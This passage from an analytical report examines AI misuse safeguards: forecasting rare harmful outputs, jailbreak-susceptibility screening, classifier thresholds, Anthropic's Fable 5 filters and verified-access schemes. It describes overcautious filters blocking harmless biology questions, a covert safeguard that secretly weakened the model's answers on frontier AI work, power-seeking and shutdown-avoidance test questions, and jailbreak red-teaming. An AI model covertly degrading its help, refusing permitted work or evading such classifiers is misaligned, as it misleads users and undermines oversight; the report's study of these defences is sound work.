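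The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot these against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts. The straight line means that log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Rarity of the prompt | Natural log of p | p | Source |
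|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −8 | 0.03% | Measured in the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −4 | 1.8% | Measured in the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1 | 37% | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 such prompts, with one answer each, could easily find no instance of the behaviour, even when the forecast predicts that at least one of the first 100,000 prompts will elicit it more than a third of the time.

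Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to judge from the forecast whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or the first decade.

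The researchers also applied the method directly to deployments. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any system prompt. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad option more likely than the alternative. Those are the questions for which a developer would need a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does with real tools.

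The method needs an accurate p for each prompt, but a small p takes many samples to measure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same help. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They steer the model to make harmful answers common, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the steered one. If the steered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

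With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), whereas 500 harmless answers from the original model would show only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.6%. Because the method requires steering the model, outside testers can use it only on open-weight models. It also uses another model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model makes mistakes.

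An independent check of the forecasts gave worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

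A forecast can be too low if the highest scores do not follow a straight line and risk rises faster than the line as prompts become rarer. It can also be too low if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time. If the test misses these attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and a better way of extending it would not help.

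Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model itself to make the forecast fit. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means a typical error shrank by a little under half. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Both sets of researchers drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, which makes the later prompts more dangerous than the test prompts. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to apply a safety measure, but a low one is weak evidence that a deployment doesn't need one.

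### Predicting a deployment's risk from similar ones

A developer with hundreds of deployments may first want to know which of them to examine closely. Helm and colleagues do this by comparing each new model or deployment with those that someone has already tested in full. Their method has five steps:

1. Keep on file the answers that the known models gave to a large set of test prompts, along with each model's attack success rate.
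2. Send the new model a few of those prompts, chosen at random.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Measure how far apart each pair of models is in its answers to the same prompts, and place all the models on a map whose distances match these as closely as possible. The researchers' map has eight dimensions.
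5. Predict the new model's attack success rate from the rates of the models near it, and average this prediction with the rate seen in its own few answers.

The last step matters because each source of information has a different weakness. If 4 of 10 attacks on the new model succeed, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The neighbours' rates are based on thousands of prompts, but they come from other models. The researchers therefore set the weights by testing them on known models. On average, the new model's own result received 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50 prompts.

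The researchers collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and used the 79 with complete data for prediction. They took the 2,622 prompts from a collection of multi-message attacks, using only the last message of each. In each of 200 rounds, they treated 50 models as known and tried to identify which of the other 29 ranked in the top quarter for susceptibility.

They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that are in the top quarter, and recall is the share of the top quarter that the method flags. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50. It did less well at separating the 100 system prompts on Gemma.

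| Prompts sent | Combined method, 79 models | Combined method, 100 system prompts | Neighbours only, 79 models, stricter judge | Own answers only, 79 models, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The neighbours are most useful when the developer can send very few prompts. With 5 prompts, adding them to the model's own answers reduced the average error in the predicted attack success rate by 4.9 percentage points. With 50 prompts, it reduced the error by only 0.2 points. Ordinary sampling therefore accounts for most of the reduction from the full 2,622 prompts to 50, and a developer who can send 50 could predict the rate almost as accurately without the map.

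Developers may be able to screen deployments without sending them dangerous requests. The test set included 254 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and a map built from answers to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as one built from answers to a typical category of harmful prompts.

The attack success rates are less reliable than the rankings. The researchers' main judge counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 10 characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. By this standard, 51% of attacks succeeded on average. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer gave substantive help, the figure was 22% on a smaller sample. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. A developer can use either judge to decide which deployments to examine first, but would get very different answers about whether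 a deployment exceeds a fixed limit.

The random split probably also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, for example, so a model treated as new could have a near-copy among the known models. A model trained in an unfamiliar way might not resemble any of them. And because the method was built around attacks that often succeed, it offers little help with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, which a sample of 10 or 50 prompts will almost never trigger.

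### Transferring a defence to similar models

In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues tested whether a defence that works well on one model also works well on models that behave similarly.

The defence was a short piece of text placed before every user request, showing one attack and one refusal of it. For each of 23 models, the researchers tried 220 such examples against 99 attacks and kept the one that let the fewest attacks succeed. They then tested each of these examples on other models, using 550 attacks, and compared several ways of choosing which model's example to use.

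A defence borrowed from another model worked less well the further apart the two models were on the map. Borrowing from the nearest tuning model reduced attack success by about 31 percentage points, 4.1 points more than borrowing from a model by the same provider (p = 0.004). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points (p = 0.04). Choosing by provider did no better than choosing at random, so a shared provider appears to be a poor guide to whether a defence will transfer.

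The smaller figure is probably nearer to the harm prevented, because the phrase list also counts useless answers as successful attacks. By that estimate, choosing by similarity stops about 9 more attacks in every 1,000. Choosing this way takes almost no extra work if the developer has already built the map for screening, so even this small gain is worthwhile for a developer who will use the defence anyway.

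Finding a good example mattered more than choosing the right model to borrow it from. One example, which paired an attack about economic exploitation with its refusal, was the best available choice for about 40% of the target models. Among the Gemma system prompts, the same example was selected for 10 of the 21 tuning deployments, and choosing by similarity gained only 1.1 points over choosing at random. A developer could get much of the benefit by finding one strong example and using it everywhere.

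Tuning could also use only a few models. Three well-chosen ones gave 93% to 99% of the benefit of using all 23, which would cut the requests needed for tuning from about 500,000 to 65,000. Grouping the 82 models by similarity put 67 of them in one group, which helps explain why three were enough.

The larger problem is that the defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With the example in place, the share they answered fell from 73% to 41%. Harmful answers fell by about as many percentage points, so the net benefit is roughly zero if both changes count equally. But real users send far more harmless requests than attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, the defence is worthwhile only if answering an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. That may be true of weapons instructions, but it is hardly true of unlicensed financial advice, which the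 test set also counted as harmful.

Helm and colleagues tested only this one kind of defence, so the results may not carry over to classifiers, steering or changes in training. They also did not test attacks that build up over a conversation, where a single example at the start may have less influence. The transfer experiment took about 1.5 million requests and cost around $1,000, so a developer could afford to repeat it with the defence it plans to use.

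## Choosing which requests receive the measure

Even a deployment that is easy to misuse handles mostly harmless requests. A pharmacist, a nursing student and someone planning a poisoning may all ask the same chatbot about the same drug, and the developer wants to stop only the poisoner. Developers usually use a safety classifier to choose which requests receive the measure. The measure can prevent harm only from requests the classifier flags, and it affects more harmless users when the classifier flags more harmless requests by mistake.

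### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution, describing the content a classifier should allow or restrict. A language model then writes examples of both. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early data set of this kind on biological weapons. Claude models had written about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking weapons information and half harmless. The data set also included disguised versions, such as translations, prompts in cipher and prompts inside known jailbreak templates, so that a classifier would learn to recognise a request whatever its form.

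A developer that wants to allow a new topic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without waiting for real cases to accumulate. But the classifier learns the developer's idea of a dangerous request, and real attackers may write differently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, including some with disguises that were not in the training data. They also tested them on 2,500 prompts that human red-teamers had used to get harmful answers from a model.

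The researchers also compared ways to reduce the computation a classifier needs. One method retrains a copy of the main model's final layer to label prompts, and reuses the computation from the earlier layers. It did slightly better than a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the computation. A probe, which adds almost no computation, did about as well as a separate classifier that would add 2%. These percentages are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

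One version of the probe averaged the model's activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because one dangerous sentence in a long document barely changes the average. A better version scored each token (a word or part of a word), kept a running average of the scores that gave half its weight to the newest token, and used the highest value the average reached.

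### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it flags the request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and flags more harmless ones. The decision rule from the first section shows where to put it. Let q be the probability that a particular request is harmful. The developer should flag the request when

q × e × H > (1 − q) × c

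Here c is the loss from flagging a harmless request. If H = 10,000 and c = 1, as before, and the measure always works, the developer should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts will overstate q when harmful requests are rare, because its score estimates how likely a request is to be harmful if both kinds are equally common. Suppose it gives a request a score of 99%, meaning that such wording is 99 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful in real use, the chance that this one is harmful is about 99 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

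The same effect appears in the totals. In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check then keeps 97% of the correct flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
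| Still flagged after the second check | 96 | 500 | 16% |

The classifier makes few mistakes on either kind of request, but about 99 of every 100 flags are false because harmful requests are so rare. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same classifier would flag 99,000 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, and 91% of its flags would be correct. To judge a classifier's flags, a developer therefore needs both its error rates and an estimate of how common harmful requests are. That estimate is hard to get when most of the evidence comes from the classifier itself.

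### Adding a second check

The second check in the example processes about 10,100 requests instead of 10 million, so it can be slow. The average computation per request is the computation for the first check plus the computation for the second multiplied by the share of requests that reach it. If a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model and passes 5% of requests to a classifier as large as the main model, the two checks add 5.1% to the main model's computation. Running the large classifier on every request would add 100%.

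Cunningham and colleagues found that their best two-stage systems used less than a tenth as much computation as the large classifier alone, without detecting significantly less. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed more false flags than true ones. The researchers measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false flags in the example. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer, because many of the researchers' harmless test prompts looked dangerous.

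*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 study described in the first section, applied the same design to a system meant for real use. Its first stage could be crude because, in one version, it passed on 100 times the share of traffic passed on in the example and left the final decision to the second stage. The final system's flag rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 flags in 10 million requests. If 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 98% of the flags would still be false.

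In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly for conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained probes on synthetic examples and tested them on more realistic conversations. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. The researchers suggest using probes as a first filter. A closer check suits these conversations better than an automatic block, because they include requests for help in a medical emergency.

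A second check still misses some harmful requests. In the example, it clears 9,500 false flags but also releases 3 harmful requests that the first stage had caught. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is less than about 3,200 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. With H = 10,000 and c = 1, the missed requests add 30,000 units of harm and the cleared flags remove 9,500, so the developer would do better to act on every flag from the first stage. For the worst harms, accepting many false positives may therefore be a reasonable choice rather than a sign of poor engineering.

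Attackers are a further problem, because a request that fools the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this, since the red-teamers whose prompts they used had been attacking other systems and knew nothing of the probes. A two-stage system might do much worse against people who could study the first-stage filter and adjust their prompts to it than its score on a fixed set of prompts suggests. The red-team results for *Constitutional Classifiers++* are better evidence, since people were attacking the system itself.

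### What happens to a flagged request

How much harm a false flag does depends on what the AI developer does with flagged requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Its programming interface blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, unless the customer had set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for a later version of the model, in which most apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

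Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. By the threshold rule, if each false flag does less harm, developers can also justify flagging more requests. But the harm depends on the use. Fallback may slightly weaken an answer in a chat, whereas one blocked step can end a whole automated job. When Anthropic ran a set of computer-use tasks on Fable 5.1, it scored the model zero on those where the safeguards intervened. A threshold that suits the chat app may be too strict for a company running thousands of automated tasks.

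Anthropic also checks requests after answering them. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. This reduces privacy even for users whose requests the classifier never flags. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system, planned in response to complaints about this, that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

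### Fable 5's biology filter

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it widened them because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not trained its models for this, but the most capable ones outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

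A gene therapist's question about viral shells may look exactly like an attacker's, so developers can't fully separate the two by reading individual requests more carefully. Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 at launch.

The filter included what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the company believes are very probably harmless but blocks anyway. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets an attacker just past the boundary reaches only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic classed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June as this kind of jailbreak. The company had made Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch.

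Anthropic reported that the safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This burden was modest across all users but heavy in a few subjects. The unsigned and unreviewed *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model around its launch on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
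|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter seems to have reacted to the subject rather than the danger, as expected from Anthropic's broad rule. The higher block rate for school biology than for virology is weaker evidence of a malfunction than it looks, because with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal.

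Other outsiders saw a similar pattern. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The cybersecurity result conflicts with the academic test's 0 out of 15 for computer security, perhaps because Vals AI asked for practical work and the academic test covered textbook facts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, but not when the author tried it again later that week.

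Anthropic narrowed the filter over the following weeks. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. After the 7 August update, the filter let through more questions about symptoms and coursework, and more of the clinical questions that health professionals ask. It still applied to professional research and drug development, and Anthropic directs people in those fields to a verified-access programme.

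In August, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims would be equivalent only if almost all fallbacks had come from such requests. If 800 of 1,000 fallbacks came from elementary and medical questions and 200 from research, an 85% fall among the 800 would leave 120. With the 200 from research, the total would be 320, a fall of 68%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own testing, and a working biologist probably noticed a change much smaller than 85%.

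### Fewer false flags and missed harmful requests

False flags can fall because a classifier becomes more accurate or because the rules allow more. Both changed in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the fall comes from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do. Writing code to exploit them still triggers the safeguards. Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% came from this decision rather than better classification.

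Anthropic also chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and says the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A developer can allow a category of work while becoming more cautious about requests near the new boundary. The model is now much less restrictive for users who check code for weaknesses, but those whose work falls just outside the permitted category may see little difference.

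Neither percentage measures how many harmful requests get through. A developer could raise the threshold to cut false flags by 85%, but it would then miss more harmful requests. For the biology update, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. It did not say what share of harmful requests either the old or the new classifier missed.

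How much this omission matters depends on the harm. Suppose a broad filter diverts 200,000 harmless requests out of 10 million, and an update stops it from diverting 85% of them, or 170,000. With H = 10,000 and c = 1, the update is worthwhile if it misses fewer than 17 additional harmful requests. If H is 1,000,000, one additional miss outweighs the gain. For biological weapons the larger value of H is surely closer to the truth, so even a small rise in the miss rate could mean the update isn't worthwhile.

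One reason to expect few additional misses is that Anthropic relaxed the filter mostly for subjects where harmful requests should be rare and the model's help adds little, such as school biology and lab results, and kept it in place for research. An attacker could still try to present a research question as a clinical one, and the public evidence doesn't show how well the revised filter resists that.

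There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Before launch, people offered rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards spent over 1,000 hours trying and did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic hired two organisations to test Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported no critical-severity jailbreaks.

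These tests are better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary misses. They covered cyber classifiers, either Fable 5's before Anthropic narrowed them or Fable 5.1's afterwards. To test the biology update directly, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both miss rates alongside the fall in false flags. It would not need to reveal the requests. Attackers might use the rates to estimate roughly how many attempts they need, which is a reason to publish ranges or to share the rates only with outside evaluators.

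### The hidden safeguard against frontier model development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that applied to work on building the most advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. When a classifier detected such work, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

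Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. AI researchers objected within hours of the launch, and the next day Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The spokesperson apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

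A hidden safeguard can plausibly be narrower than a visible one. When a block is visible, an evader knows that an attempt has failed and can reword the request until one version gets through. To stop this, the developer has to block the rewordings too, along with harmless requests that resemble them. An evader gets less feedback from a hidden safeguard, so the developer can apply it to fewer requests. The spokesperson's warning about more false positives is consistent with this reasoning.

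However, the 0.03% figure does not show that the safeguard was precise. At that rate, 3,000 requests in 10 million would be affected. If 100 of the 10 million came from the developers Anthropic was worried about, at least 2,900 of the flags would be false. A low flag rate limits how many people a safeguard affects, but it is little evidence that the safeguard affects the people it was meant for.

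A hidden false positive also does more harm than a visible one. Someone who sees a fallback notice can complain or use another tool, but someone who unknowingly gets weakened advice on training code may spend days looking for the fault. If the visible safeguard has to flag three times as many harmless requests, the hidden one is better for users only when each of its mistakes does less than three times as much harm, and a few days of wasted work would easily exceed that.

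Secrecy also causes problems beyond the flagged requests. Once users know that the model sometimes weakens its answers on purpose, they have to wonder whether any poor answer in that field was deliberate. Understanding AI reports that critics worried the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would prevent academic researchers from measuring the model's performance. The developer also loses a source of corrections, because users can't report mistakes they can't see. Users complained about Fable 5's visible biology filter, and Anthropic has asked for such feedback to improve its safeguards.

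Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights and intellectually consistent, and calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Goldman quotes others who objected to any restriction on AI research, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for that research while limiting everyone else. Making the safeguard visible addresses the first objection but not the second.

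A developer could keep some of the benefit of secrecy by telling users when a request triggers a safeguard but not which words triggered it. Users would know to go elsewhere, and someone trying to evade the safeguard would learn less from each attempt. Repeated attempts would still reveal what triggers the safeguard, so the developer would also have to watch for users who keep rewording blocked requests.

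### Steering only when a detector fires

A detector can also determine when to steer a model, so that steering doesn't affect ordinary responses. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses two directions in the model's activations. The condition direction separates the prompts to act on from other prompts, and the behaviour direction makes the model more likely to refuse. As the model processes a prompt, the method measures how closely the model's activations match the condition direction. It adds the behaviour direction if the match passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

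This method combines a classifier with a measure, so the base-rate arithmetic applies to it too. Its false positives are harmless prompts that the model refuses because of the added direction. These refusals annoy users just as much as a separate classifier's false positives, though they may take less compute to produce.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the on-off switch with an adjustment that varies with the prompt. If h is the list of activations, the method replaces it with

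h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of activations into another. The researchers choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction for harmful ones. In mathematical terms, the activations of harmless prompts lie in or near the matrix's null space, the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Ordinary prompts then pass almost unchanged without any explicit decision about whether to steer. The protection extends only as far as the examples, and a harmless prompt unlike any the researchers used may still get an unwanted push towards refusal.

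Both methods mainly improve selection. *BarrierSteer* (2026) provides a test of how much that helps. Its method learns a boundary between safe and unsafe activations and, when the activations are about to cross it, changes them enough to keep them on the safe side. The paper uses Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, to compare this method with two that apply a fixed intervention when a detector fires.

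| Defence | Attack success rate | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | – |
| First fixed intervention | 18.2% | 7% |
| Second fixed intervention | 12.5% | 36% |
| BarrierSteer | 0% | 100% |

The fixed interventions prevented little, but the success rates alone don't show whether the detectors or the interventions were the problem. The share of harm prevented is the share of harmful requests the detector catches multiplied by the share of those that the intervention stops. A result of 36% could mean that the detector catches every harmful request and the intervention stops 36% of them, that the detector catches 36% and the intervention stops all of those, or that each works 60% of the time. A developer could find out which part is weak by applying the intervention to every harmful prompt, whether or not the detector fires. If attack success stayed near 12.5%,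 a better detector would not help.

BarrierSteer's 0% doesn't settle the matter either, because the method changes both when to intervene and how strongly. The result also covers only one model and a fixed set of attacks. As with any test that finds no successful attacks, the true rate could be above zero, and attackers who knew how the method worked might find successful prompts outside the set.

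Good selection can still make a weak measure worth using. Suppose an intervention costs 1 per request and stops only 7% of the harmful requests it acts on. Using it on all 10 million requests in the earlier example would cost 10 million and prevent 7 harms, a benefit of only 70,000 at H = 10,000. Using it only on the roughly 10,100 requests that the classifier flags would prevent almost as many harms for about 10,100, so the benefit would clearly exceed the cost.

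About 93 of the 100 harmful requests would still succeed, so the model would still not be safe. A classifier that caught all 100 would prevent less than 0.1 additional harms on average, while an intervention that stopped 36% of flagged requests would prevent about 29 more.

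## Choosing which users receive the measure

A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, may ask a model the same questions as a criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to exploit it. Developers therefore also consider evidence about the person or organisation making the request.

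Developers use this evidence for verification and for prediction. With verification, a measure applies to everyone by default, and the developer lifts it for people who prove who they are. With prediction, the developer adds the measure only for the minority whose behaviour suggests that they need it.

Under the threshold rule for flagging requests, the right decision can depend on who is asking. Suppose a request for a working exploit is harmful 1 time in 1,000 when it comes from the public and 1 time in 50,000 when it comes from a verified security professional. With the earlier cut-off of about 1 in 10,000, the developer should block the public's request and answer the professional's. A wrong block also harms the professional more, because it interrupts paid work. If the harm is 20 times as great, the cut-off for professionals rises to about 1 in 500.

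### Lifting a measure for verified users

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it had treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI asks individuals for government ID, runs bank-style know-your-customer checks, and considers other signals such as device health. An outside company, Persona, does the verification.

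In April, OpenAI created further access tiers for people willing to do more to show that they are defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In August, it added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue gives members OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds a specialised model and lets members carry out offensive tasks (The Stack, *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*).

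Each approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and someone with Blue access has to apply separately for Red. Members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Applicants OpenAI doesn't approve keep the standard models with the standard safeguards.

Anthropic runs two similar programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate defensive work triggers the safeguards, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives research organisations access to its most capable models for internal work. Unverified users get the usual fallback. The cyber programme doesn't cover Opus 5.5, so a verified security team that wants fewer restrictions has to use the older Opus 5.

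Anthropic also says it is using "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks, but doesn't say what they are. An account's history may therefore affect which requests go through, even for people who have never applied for verification. They can report a wrongful block through the feedback form, but they can't tell whether a signal about their account contributed to it.

### When flags count against an account

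OpenAI's early safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex acted on accounts as well as requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber ability. Users whose accounts were affected could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, which required proof of identity.

Waiting for several flags before acting on an account protects most users from a single mistake. Suppose a developer acts when an account collects 5 flags in 200 requests. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary programmer's requests, independently of one another, the chance of reaching 5 is about 2 in a million. If it flags 5% of a penetration tester's requests, the chance is 97%, and it is the same for an attacker who sends the same requests. Counting flags can separate people who do security work from people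 who don't, but telling defenders from attackers requires further evidence, such as proof of identity.

In February 2026 some users found that the weaker model was answering them without notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News forum thread, a paying user of OpenAI's programming tool Codex wrote that it had suddenly become much slower. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response on 12 February in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, though the log didn't show why. According to a later message in the thread, the problem returned even though the user had verified their identity.

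A software bug may be part of the explanation. In another online discussion, *OpenAI requires ID verification for GPT-5.3-Codex, silently reroutes requests*, a commenter gave a second-hand account that a bug had led OpenAI to flag some users wrongly for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. *Cyber Safety* doesn't mention the bug. It says OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but doesn't give a number or share of users.

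The remedy depends on the cause of the error. OpenAI can fix a bug without letting more attackers through, but it can't so easily remove false positives on ambiguous security work. The share of traffic rerouted also reveals little about the burden on particular groups. If security professionals send 1% of all requests, a safeguard could reroute half of their requests while affecting only 0.5% of traffic.

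The lack of notice made these errors harder to find and correct. At the time, an early test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice when requests were rerouted, and OpenAI said it would add notices to its other products within days. API customers could check their logs to see which model had responded. Users of the other products could only notice that answers had become slower or worse, much as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. OpenAI seems to have left these users uninformed because it hadn't finished adding the notices, not because it had a policy of hiding the rerouting.

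### Lighter penalties and limited appeals

OpenAI said in February that Trusted Access would not suit everyone, so it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. It still uses account-level checks for GPT-5.6, a later family of models, but with milder consequences. OpenAI says the system may pause a request for an extra safety check, then continue or withhold the answer. A user who doesn't want to wait can choose a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says it will not switch models without telling the user.

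If an account has recently sent many requests that seem risky, the extra checks may run on all its requests to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, even those unrelated to security or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flags extend them, so a penetration tester whose daily work keeps triggering flags could face them for months. Reporting a bad response with the thumbs-down button doesn't lift the checks, and people whose legitimate requests are blocked repeatedly have to contact support.

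Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company that builds products on OpenAI's models can temporarily lose access to a model after enough suspicious activity. If the company has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one person's requests could cause thousands of others to lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A company that thinks a suspension is wrong can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

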